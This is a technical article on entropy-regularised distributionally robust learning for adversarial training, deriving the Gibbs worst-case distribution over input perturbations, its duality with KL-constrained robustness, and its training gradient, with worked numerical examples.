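# Entropy-regularised distributionally robust learning and the Gibbs distribution over input perturbations

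## Adversarial training and the move from one worst input to a distribution

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not ruin its prediction. The standard method searches for the most damaging change to each training input within a permitted range and fits the model to the changed input. Entropy-regularised distributionally robust learning replaces this single change with a probability distribution over the permitted changes. It chooses the distribution that maximises the model's expected loss minus a penalty for deviating from a fixed reference distribution. This problem has an exact solution, known in physics as the Gibbs distribution.

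In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a trained neural network can give a wrong answer after a change to its input that a person would hardly notice. Both methods respond to this weakness. Inputs built to exploit it are called adversarial examples. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lists real-world cases, including stickers that defeat stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition, and voice commands that people cannot hear. It groups these with jailbreaks of large language models, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

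### Training against the worst perturbation

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its loss $f$ measures how wrong it is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, measured in nats. The loss is about 0.11 nats when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 nats when it is 0.01. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over the training examples. That average includes only the training inputs themselves, so minimising it does not directly constrain the model's behaviour on nearby inputs.

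Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, closed this gap by writing the attacker into the objective. They first fix a perturbation set, the inputs that an attacker may substitute for $x$. It is usually a ball $B_\rho(x)$ of radius $\rho$ around $x$; in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means that each pixel may change by at most $\rho$. Training then solves

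$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in B_\rho(x_i)} f_\theta(x', y_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of $x_i$. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. If the inner maximum is small for some example, no permitted perturbation of that example can produce a large loss, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one.

To approximate the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

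$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f(x^t))\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\rho$ from its original value. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes one such step of full size $\rho$. Once PGD has produced a perturbed input, training updates the parameters with an ordinary gradient step on the loss at that input. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

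Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They set $\rho = 0.3$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. An ordinarily trained network classified 99.2% of test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single gradient-sign step on each image. They trained the same kind of network against PGD with 40 steps of 0.01 from a random start, and it classified 98.8% of clean images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack, was 89.3% under a stronger PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

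Colour photographs were much harder. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy against 20-step PGD was 45.8% when each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

### Why the inner maximum is hard to find

Gradient ascent reliably finds the highest point of a concave function, because such a function has no lower peaks where the ascent could get stuck. A neural network's loss is generally not concave in its input, so PGD climbs to a local maximum with no guarantee that it is the highest in the ball.

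Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that exact maximisation is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Building on work by Guy Katz and colleagues, they first consider the yes-or-no question of whether the perturbation set contains an input with loss at least $b$. With suitable network weights, an algorithm that answers this question could also solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem that asks whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Computing the maximum loss would also answer the yes-or-no question, so maximisation is at least as hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network.

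This result covers the worst case over networks and leaves open how hard the problem is for the networks people actually train. Experiments on trained networks are more encouraging. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, yet their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD, but they concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. Because every run used the same gradient method, the experiment is good evidence about what gradient methods find but much weaker evidence about the true maximum.

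The quality of the search also affects the defence. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single-step perturbations at a large radius, the network overfitted to that narrow family of attacks and was not robust to PGD. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) extend this concern to training on the output of any single attack algorithm. They propose modelling the perturbations around each input with a distribution, so that training covers many adversarial examples.

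### The same problem, written with distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the decision that minimises the worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. It falls between stochastic programming, which assumes a single distribution, and robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst single outcome, however unlikely. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

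Adversarial training already has this form. Fix the model and one example, and write $f(x')$ for the loss at the perturbed input $x'$. Let the adversary choose any distribution $Q$ that puts all its mass on the perturbation set. Then

$$\sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}[f(x')] \;=\; \max_{x' \in B_\rho(x)} f(x').$$

An average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them, so the left side is at most the right. A distribution with all its mass on a maximiser attains the right side, so the two are equal.

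The equality also holds for the dataset as a whole, but stating it requires a distance between distributions. One distribution can be thought of as a pile of sand that has to be moved into the shape of another. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much sand travels from each place to each other place. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand travels under the plan that minimises that average. The $\infty$-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$, is the longest distance any of the sand travels under the plan that minimises that longest distance. If half the sand sits at 0 and half at 10, and the half at 10 has to move to 10.2, the average distance is 0.1 and the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance is 0.2.

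The longest trip is the right quantity for an attacker who may move every input by up to $\rho$ and none of them further. Write $P$ for the distribution of the data and $P'$ for the distribution after an attack. Labels stay fixed, which Sinha and colleagues arrange by giving infinite cost to any plan that changes one. Then

$$\sup_{P' :\, W_\infty(P', P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{P'}[f] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\rho(x)} f(x')\Big].$$

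To see why, take any $P'$ on the left. Some transport plan turns $P$ into $P'$ without moving any mass further than $\rho$, so each unit of mass lands inside the ball around its starting point. The loss there is at most the maximum over that ball, and averaging over the data shows that the left side is at most the right. Conversely, sending each $x$ to a maximiser in its ball gives a distribution that is within the budget and attains the average of the maxima.

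This requires that choosing a maximiser for every $x$ gives a well-behaved function of $x$. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) works out the exact conditions. It is enough that the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input, meaning that it never jumps down in the limit. The cross-entropy loss of a standard network meets this condition because it is continuous. Sources credit the result to different people. Kuhn and colleagues credit Rui Gao and co-authors, who proved it in 2017 for discrete data distributions and later extended it to general ones. Papers on adversarial training, such as *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), tend to cite work by Matthew Staib and Stefanie Jegelka, also from 2017.

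Kim and Kwon describe the same attacker through a transport cost that is zero up to the radius and infinite beyond it, and show that the best achievable error can still change abruptly. In their example, three classes each consist of a single point, and the three perturbation sets share exactly one location. The attacker can move every point there, so the classifier can only guess and errs with probability 2/3. If one of the points shifts away even slightly, the attacker can merge only the other two classes, and the error drops to 1/3.

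### Collapse onto the worst input

The equalities between maxima and expectations show that letting the adversary choose a distribution does not by itself change the value of the objective. An optimal $Q$ must put all its mass on maximisers of the loss. If the maximiser is unique, $Q$ is a point mass on that one worst input. If several inputs tie, any mixture of them is equally good. Dong and colleagues note that without a further term, their own distributional training method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

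This happens because expected loss is linear in $Q$. An equal mixture of two distributions has an expected loss halfway between theirs, so it never exceeds the larger of the two. To make a spread-out distribution optimal, the objective needs a term that penalises concentration and is curved in $Q$.

Such a penalty needs a starting point, a distribution that costs the adversary nothing. This is the reference distribution $\nu$. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, use the uniform distribution on the ball $B_\rho(x)$, so that an adversary who makes no effort adds uniform random noise to the input. The penalty itself is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy,

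$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim Q}\left[\log \frac{dQ}{d\nu}(x')\right],$$

which is the average, under $Q$, of the logarithm of how much more density $Q$ gives to a point than $\nu$ does. It is zero when $Q = \nu$ and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $Q$ puts mass where $\nu$ has none, so the adversary cannot leave the ball.

Dong and colleagues instead reward the adversary for the entropy of $Q$, which measures how spread out $Q$ is. For a uniform reference, this is equivalent to penalising the KL divergence, because the divergence equals the logarithm of the ball's volume minus the entropy of $Q$, and the volume does not depend on $Q$.

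To see how the penalty behaves, suppose the perturbation set contains only two inputs, A with a loss of 2 nats and B with a loss of 0, and that $\nu$ gives each probability 1/2. If $Q$ puts probability $q$ on A, the expected loss under $Q$ is $2q$ and the divergence of $Q$ from $\nu$ is $q\log(2q) + (1-q)\log(2(1-q))$.

| Probability of A under $Q$ | Expected loss | KL divergence from $\nu$ (nats) |
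|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.637 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.693 |

Raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.8 to the loss and 0.368 nats to the divergence, or about 0.46 nats per unit of loss. Raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.02 to the loss but 0.056 nats to the divergence, or 2.8 nats per unit. This ratio grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. An adversary facing any fixed positive penalty per nat will therefore keep $q$ below 1, even though the divergence at $q = 1$ is only $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

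The divergence also depends on the reference. If $\nu$ gave A a probability of only 0.01, putting all the mass on A would give a divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats. With $N$ equally likely inputs, concentrating on one of them gives a divergence of $\log N$, which grows without bound as $N$ increases. For a uniform reference on a ball of real-valued images, a point mass has infinite divergence, so the adversary can't put all its mass on the single worst input while keeping the divergence finite.

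## The entropy penalty and the Gibbs form of the worst-case distribution

Suppose the adversary pays a price $\eta > 0$ for each nat of KL divergence from the reference distribution $\nu$. For one training input, its problem is then

$$\max_{Q}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)\Big\}.$$

The price $\eta$ is the temperature, a name that comes from physics. A high temperature keeps the adversary near $\nu$, and a low one lets it concentrate on the highest losses. The solution and its value are

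$$\frac{dQ_\eta}{d\nu}(x')=\frac{\exp(f(x')/\eta)}{\mathbb{E}_\nu[\exp(f/\eta)]},\qquad V_\eta=\eta\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\exp(f/\eta)\big].$$

$Q_\eta$ is the Gibbs distribution, also known as the exponential tilt of $\nu$. Its density at each perturbed input is the reference density times the exponential of loss divided by temperature, normalised so that the total probability is 1. $V_\eta$ is the soft worst-case loss. If two perturbations have equal density under $\nu$ and one has a loss 1 nat higher, its density under $Q_\eta$ is $e \approx 2.7$ times the other's at $\eta = 1$ and about 22,000 times the other's at $\eta = 0.1$.

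### Why the Gibbs distribution is optimal

The proof rests on one identity, which holds for every $Q$ with finite divergence from $\nu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)\;=\;V_\eta-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\eta).$$

To derive it, take the logarithm of the Gibbs density. Since $V_\eta/\eta$ is the logarithm of the normalising constant,

$$\log\frac{dQ_\eta}{d\nu}=\frac{f-V_\eta}{\eta}.$$

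The exponential is positive everywhere, so $Q_\eta$ gives some probability to every region that $\nu$ does. Any $Q$ with a density relative to $\nu$ therefore also has one relative to $Q_\eta$, and the two log densities differ by the expression above:

$$\log\frac{dQ}{dQ_\eta}=\log\frac{dQ}{d\nu}-\frac{f-V_\eta}{\eta}.$$

Averaging both sides under $Q$ turns the first two terms into KL divergences. Multiplying by $\eta$ then gives $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\eta)=\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\nu)-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]+V_\eta$, which is the identity rearranged.

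On the right-hand side of the identity, $Q$ appears only in $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\eta)$. A KL divergence is never negative, because Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\eta)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{dQ_\eta}{dQ}\Big]\le\log\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\frac{dQ_\eta}{dQ}\Big]\le\log 1=0,$$

and the logarithm is strictly concave, so equality requires $Q = Q_\eta$. A maximiser therefore exists, it is unique, and the adversary's best value is $V_\eta$. The argument never uses concavity of the loss. However many local maxima $f$ has in the perturbation set, the penalised problem has a single solution, because the problem is concave in $Q$ whatever the shape of $f$. The difficulty has moved into $V_\eta$, which contains an average over a ball with as many dimensions as the input has pixels.

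The formula predates machine learning. In *Elementary Principles in Statistical Mechanics* (1902), J. Willard Gibbs proved the physical version, in which the optimal distribution weights each state of a system by $\exp(-\text{energy}/\text{temperature})$. Setting energy equal to minus the loss gives the adversary's problem. Mathematicians usually name the formula after Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan, who published on it in the 1970s. In *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), Pierre Alquier credits Kullback with the finite case and Donsker and Varadhan with the general one, and proves the formula through the same identity. PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of a model drawn at random from a distribution over models. The learner balances training error against divergence from a prior, and the best distribution weights each model by the exponential of minus its error,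 scaled by a constant. The adversary solves the same problem with inputs in place of models and the sign of the loss reversed.

Alquier states the formula for bounded functions. This covers adversarial training on a closed ball, where the cross-entropy of a standard network is continuous and therefore bounded. The formula also holds under weaker conditions. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) requires only that the exponential have a finite average, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) also allows the exponential weight to be zero in places, provided its average is positive. For some unbounded losses, the expected loss and the divergence are both infinite at $Q_\eta$. Their difference then makes sense only as the expectation of $f-\eta\log(dQ_\eta/d\nu)$, a function that equals $V_\eta$ at every point.

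Because the identity is an equality, an adversary that uses $Q$ instead of $Q_\eta$ falls short of $V_\eta$ by exactly $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\eta)$. This matters whenever a method restricts the adversary to a convenient family. Dong and colleagues, for instance, transform Gaussian samples so that they stay inside the perturbation set, and search over the Gaussian's means and variances. Such a family will rarely contain $Q_\eta$. Its best member minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\eta)$, which can be small even when $Q$ misses whole regions where $Q_\eta$ has mass. If $Q_\eta$ splits its mass equally between two separate regions, and $Q$ is proportional to it on one and zero on the other, the divergence is $\log 2$, so the adversary loses only about $0.69\eta$.

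### Five perturbations at temperature 1

Suppose the perturbation set contains five inputs with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3 nats, and $\nu$ gives each a probability of 0.2. At $\eta = 1$, the exponentials of the losses are 1.105, 1.221, 1.649, 2.718 and 20.086, and their sum is 26.779. Dividing each by the sum gives Gibbs weights of 0.041, 0.046, 0.062, 0.102 and 0.750. For finitely many equally likely perturbations, this calculation is the softmax function. The soft worst-case loss is $V_1=\log(26.779/5)\approx 1.68$, between the mean loss of 0.96 and the maximum of 3.

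The identity can be checked by comparing the Gibbs distribution with other choices the adversary might make:

| Distribution $Q$ | Expected loss | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\nu)$ | Loss minus penalty | Shortfall from $V_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, $Q=\nu$ | 0.960 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.718 |
| Half on the worst input, the rest spread evenly | 1.725 | 0.223 | 1.502 | 0.176 |
| Gibbs, $Q_1$ | 2.396 | 0.717 | 1.678 | 0 |
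| All on the worst input | 3.000 | 1.609 | 1.391 | 0.288 |

The shortfall in the last row is $-\log 0.750\approx 0.288$, the divergence from $Q_1$ of a point mass on the worst input. Moving from the Gibbs distribution to that point mass would raise the expected loss by 0.60 but the penalty by 0.89.

The log density of $Q_\eta$ relative to $\nu$ is $(f-V_\eta)/\eta$, so $Q_\eta$ gives a perturbation more probability than $\nu$ does if its loss exceeds $V_\eta$, and less if its loss is below $V_\eta$. In this example $V_\eta$ is 1.68, so only the perturbation with a loss of 3 has its weight raised above 0.2.

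With cross-entropy loss, $f=-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. At temperature 1, the Gibbs distribution therefore weights each perturbation by $\exp(f)=1/p$. The value $V_1$ is minus the logarithm of the harmonic mean of $p$, while the ordinary average loss is minus the logarithm of the geometric mean. In the example, the geometric mean is 0.38, the harmonic mean is 0.19, and $p$ under the worst perturbation is 0.05.

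### From one input to a whole dataset

For a dataset, Wang and colleagues let the adversary choose a single transport plan $\gamma$, a joint distribution of a clean input $z$ and a perturbed input $z'$. The clean inputs must follow the data distribution $\hat P$, and $z'$ must lie within distance $\rho$ of $z$. The reference plan $\gamma_0$ draws $z$ from $\hat P$ and then $z'$ from $\nu_z$, the uniform distribution on the ball around $z$. The adversary maximises the expected loss at $z'$ minus $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\|\gamma_0)$.

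Their strong duality theorem covers a whole class of divergences. In the KL case, it equates the maximum over plans with the average of the one-input values,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\hat P}\Big[\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\nu_z}\big[\exp(f(z')/\eta)\big]\Big].$$

With $n$ training examples, the worst-case distribution of perturbed inputs is the mixture $\frac1n\sum_i Q_{\eta,i}$, where $Q_{\eta,i}$ is the Gibbs distribution on the ball around example $i$.

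The proof splits each plan into the data distribution and a conditional distribution $\gamma_z$ of the perturbed input given the clean one. Since $\gamma$ and $\gamma_0$ have the same distribution of clean inputs, the divergence between the plans is the average over $z$ of $\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_z\|\nu_z)$. The expected loss is also an average over $z$. Nothing else links the choices of $\gamma_z$ for different training inputs, so the adversary can optimise each one separately.

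Wang and colleagues then solve each small problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. With the KL penalty, the dual problem is

$$\min_\mu\;\Big\{\mu+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\exp((f-\mu)/\eta)-1\big]\Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\exp((f-\mu)/\eta)]=1$, so $\mu=V_\eta$. The multiplier $\mu$ is the break-even loss from the five-perturbation example. The corresponding condition on the density ratio $\zeta=d\gamma_z/d\nu_z$ is $f-\mu=\eta\log\zeta$. The marginal entropy penalty grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, so the density ratio that balances a given loss grows exponentially with the loss.

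The theorem requires only that the loss be measurable and that each plan have well-behaved conditional distributions, so that the splitting step is valid. The loss may take the value $+\infty$ and need not be continuous or concave. The condition on plans always holds for real-valued images, and more generally on Polish spaces, the standard setting of probability theory. The worst-case distribution exists only if the optimality condition also has a solution for almost every training input. With the KL penalty, the Gibbs density is that solution wherever its normalising constant is finite.

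The mixture is generally not a Gibbs distribution. Each component has its own normalising constant and keeps a weight of $1/n$, so the adversary cannot move probability from an easy training example to a hard one. The penalty applies to the plan, not just to the resulting perturbed dataset, so where two balls overlap, the penalty depends on which training input the mass came from.

*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also constructs an exponential worst-case plan, with a transport cost subtracted from the loss. That result requires a finite transport cost, but a hard radius makes the cost infinite beyond $\rho$, so the hard-radius case needs a separate theorem.

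### How the answer depends on the reference

Dong and colleagues reward the Shannon entropy $H(Q)$ instead of penalising KL divergence from a uniform reference. Both objectives have the same optimal $Q$, but on a finite set of $T$ perturbations the entropy objective is higher by $\eta\log T$, which follows from a formula in *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level* (2023). In the five-perturbation example, the maximum of expected loss plus entropy is $1.68+\log 5\approx 3.29$, higher than any of the losses.

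On a ball of real-valued images, the constant is $\eta$ times the logarithm of the volume. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each value can move by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, the log volume is $3072\log 16\approx 8517$ nats in those units, but about $-8505$ nats when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At $\eta = 0.01$, the entropy version of the objective is about 85 nats above $V_\eta$ on the first scale and about 85 nats below it on the second. The constant does not affect the optimal distribution or the training gradient, but it makes the reported value meaningless as a loss. *Information on trajectories* (2026) states the Gibbs formula for a reference measure with any finite total mass, which covers both the entropy reward, where the reference is volume on the ball, and the KL penalty, where that volume is divided by its total.

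The equivalence with entropy fails when the reference $\nu$ is not uniform. If $\nu$ has density $n(x')$, then $-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\nu)=\eta H(Q)+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\log n]$. The adversary therefore behaves as if the loss were $f+\eta\log n$, which favours inputs where $n$ is large. Suppose that in the five-perturbation example $\nu$ gives the worst input a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.2475. At $\eta=1$ the worst input's Gibbs weight drops from 0.75 to 0.11 and $V_1$ drops from 1.68 to 0.62, although the model and the largest loss are unchanged. A low soft worst-case loss can therefore mean either that the model resists perturbation or that $\nu$ assigns little probability to the inputs where it fails. The variational formula holds for any $\nu$ and does not help in choosing one.

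A reference with unbounded support adds the danger that the average of the exponential diverges. Let the perturbation be a single number $\delta$ with loss $a\delta^2$, where $a>0$, and let the reference be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The integrand in $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\exp(f/\eta)]$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{a\delta^2}{\eta}-\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which has a finite integral only if $\eta>2a\sigma^2$. Above that threshold,

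$$V_\eta=-\frac{\eta}{2}\log\Big(1-\frac{2a\sigma^2}{\eta}\Big),$$

and the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian with variance $\eta\sigma^2/(\eta-2a\sigma^2)$. With $a=\sigma=1$ the threshold is 2. At $\eta=4$ the adversary doubles the variance and $V_\eta$ is 1.39. At $\eta=2.1$ it raises the variance to 21, and $V_\eta$ is 3.20. At $\eta=2$ or below, the adversary can make its penalised objective as large as it likes by choosing ever wider Gaussians, and no worst-case distribution exists.

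The quadratic loss in this example could be the squared error of a linear regression. Cross-entropy on a ReLU network grows at most linearly in the input, because the network's outputs are piecewise linear, so a Gaussian reference keeps the average finite at every temperature. With a Laplace reference, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-|\delta|/b)$, a loss of $c|\delta|$ gives a finite average only if $\eta>cb$. On a bounded ball with a bounded loss, the average is always finite.

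### The gradient for training

Training needs the gradient of $V_\eta$ in the model's parameters $\theta$. The reference does not depend on $\theta$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta V_\eta=\eta\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\exp(f_\theta/\eta)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta/\eta\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\exp(f_\theta/\eta)\big]}=\mathbb{E}_{Q_\eta}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta\big].$$

This is the ordinary loss gradient averaged over the Gibbs distribution. The calculation requires exchanging the gradient and the expectation, which is valid if, for example, $f_\theta$ is continuously differentiable in $\theta$ with a bounded gradient over the ball.

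Wang and colleagues derive the same formula from Danskin's theorem, which min-max training also relies on. Dong and colleagues note that the theorem requires the adversary's set of choices to be compact, which a set of probability distributions may not be. They prove a replacement for families whose densities are bounded and equicontinuous, meaning that the densities share a limit on how abruptly they can vary. If the objective is also continuously differentiable in $\theta$, their result guarantees a derivative in each direction, and a full gradient where the adversary has a single best distribution. An adversary free to choose any distribution always has a single best one, and differentiating $V_\eta$ directly avoids the compactness question.

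Uniqueness also removes the kinks of the min-max objective. Suppose two equally likely perturbations have losses $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$. The larger loss is $1+|\theta|$, whose slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$ at $\theta=0$, where the worst perturbation changes. The soft worst-case loss is $1+\eta\log\cosh(\theta/\eta)$, whose slope $\tanh(\theta/\eta)$ passes smoothly through zero at $\theta=0$, where the two Gibbs weights are equal.

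### Two losses that are easy to confuse

The average loss under the Gibbs distribution, $\mathbb{E}_{Q_\eta}[f]$, is a different objective from $V_\eta$ and exceeds it by the penalty $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\|\nu)$. In the five-perturbation example, the Gibbs-averaged loss is 2.40 and $V_1$ is 1.68.

The gradients differ as well. When $\theta$ changes, the losses change and so do the Gibbs weights. Differentiating the Gibbs density gives $\nabla_\theta\log(dQ_\eta/d\nu)=(\nabla_\theta f-\mathbb{E}_{Q_\eta}[\nabla_\theta f])/\eta$, and the product rule then yields

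$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_\eta}[f]=\mathbb{E}_{Q_\eta}[\nabla_\theta f]+\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{Q_\eta}\big(f,\nabla_\theta f\big).$$

The covariance term comes from the shift in the weights. It is absent from $\nabla_\theta V_\eta$ because $Q_\eta$ maximises the penalised objective. At this maximum, a small shift in the weights changes the expected loss and the penalty by equal amounts to first order, which cancel.

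The extra term can reverse the direction in which training pushes the loss at an individual perturbation. Both gradients are weighted sums of the loss gradients at the five perturbed inputs, with these coefficients at $\eta=1$:

| Loss at the perturbed input | Coefficient in the gradient of $V_1$ | Coefficient in the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_{Q_1}[f]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | −0.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.046 | −0.055 |
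| 0.5 | 0.062 | −0.055 |
| 1 | 0.102 | −0.040 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.203 |

A step that lowers $V_1$ pushes all five losses down, whereas a step that lowers the Gibbs-averaged loss pushes four of them up. Raising a low loss shifts some of the adversary's probability away from the worst input, so the average falls. For example, with only two perturbations, whose losses are 2 and 0, raising the lower loss to 0.5 reduces the Gibbs-averaged loss from 1.76 to 1.73 at $\eta=1$, although the model has become worse on one input and no better on the other. $V_1$ rises in this example, as it does whenever any loss increases on a set with positive probability under $\nu$.

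A program that computes softmax weights from sampled losses follows the gradient formula for $V_\eta$ if it treats the weights as constants during differentiation. If it also differentiates through the weights, it trains on the Gibbs-averaged loss instead. Dong and colleagues' algorithm holds the adversary's distribution fixed while it updates the model, as the formula for $V_\eta$ requires.

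## How the dual variable sets the temperature

The penalised adversary pays a fixed price $\eta$ for each nat of KL divergence and may use as many nats as it likes. The alternative is to fix the amount of divergence. The adversary then has a KL budget $r$ and solves

$$W_r=\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)\le r.$$

Hu and Hong (2012), in *Kullback-Leibler divergence constrained distributionally robust optimization*, solved this problem for general reference distributions, discrete or continuous. Attach a Lagrange multiplier $\eta\ge 0$ to the constraint. The Lagrangian is $\mathbb{E}_Q[f]-\eta(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\nu)-r)$, which is the penalised objective plus the constant $\eta r$. The Gibbs distribution therefore maximises it for each $\eta>0$, and minimising the result over $\eta$ gives the dual problem:

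$$W_r=\inf_{\eta\ge 0}\Big\{\eta r+\eta\log\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\exp(f/\eta)\big]\Big\}=\inf_{\eta\ge0}\{\eta r+V_\eta\}.$$

The constraint's multiplier $\eta$ is the temperature. At $\eta=0$, the expression takes its limiting value, the essential maximum of the loss $f$, which is the smallest number that $f$ exceeds with probability zero under $\nu$.

The identity behind the Gibbs formula also proves this duality. For any $Q$ within the budget and any $\eta>0$,

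$$\mathbb{E}_Q[f]=V_\eta+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\eta)\le V_\eta+\eta r.$$

Every temperature thus gives an upper bound on what the adversary can achieve. The bound is exact when $Q=Q_\eta$ and $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\|\nu)=r$, so any Gibbs distribution whose KL divergence from $\nu$ equals $r$ solves the constrained problem.

### From a budget to a temperature

To find that temperature, write $\beta=1/\eta$ and $\Lambda(\beta)=\log\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^{\beta f}]$. The first two derivatives of $\Lambda$ are the mean and variance of the loss under $Q_\eta$, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\|\nu)=\beta\Lambda'(\beta)-\Lambda(\beta)$. The derivative of this divergence in $\beta$ is $\beta\Lambda''(\beta)$. Changing variables back to $\eta$ gives

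$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\,\|\,\nu)=-\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{Q_\eta}(f)}{\eta^3}.$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\|\nu)$ strictly decreases as the temperature $\eta$ rises, unless the loss $f$ is constant. The dual objective has slope $r-\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\|\nu)$ and second derivative $\mathrm{Var}_{Q_\eta}(f)/\eta^3$, so it is convex in $\eta$ and reaches its minimum where the divergence equals the budget $r$.

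For the five equally likely perturbations with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 3, the correspondence is as follows:

| Temperature $\eta$ | Budget $r$ (nats) | Weight on the worst input | Constrained worst-case loss $W_r$ | Soft worst-case loss $V_\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.244 | 1.081 | 1.019 |
| 1.852 | 0.223 | 0.493 | 1.742 | 1.329 |
| 1 | 0.717 | 0.750 | 2.396 | 1.678 |
| 0.25 | 1.606 | 0.9996 | 2.999 | 2.598 |

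A distribution that puts half its probability on the worst input and spreads the rest evenly also uses a budget of 0.223 nats, but its expected loss is 1.725, compared with 1.742 for the Gibbs distribution.

Since the divergence is monotone in $\eta$, bisection finds the temperature. It starts with an interval that contains the temperature, computes the divergence at the midpoint, and keeps the upper half if the divergence exceeds the budget or the lower half if it falls short. Twenty halvings shrink the interval about a million-fold. If the losses span a range of $R$, their variance is at most $R^2/4$ under any distribution. Integrating the derivative gives $\mathrm{KL}(Q_\eta\|\nu)\le R^2/(8\eta^2)$, so $R/\sqrt{8r}$ is a safe upper end for the interval. Each trial temperature can reuse the losses already computed at a sample of perturbations, with no further pass through the network.

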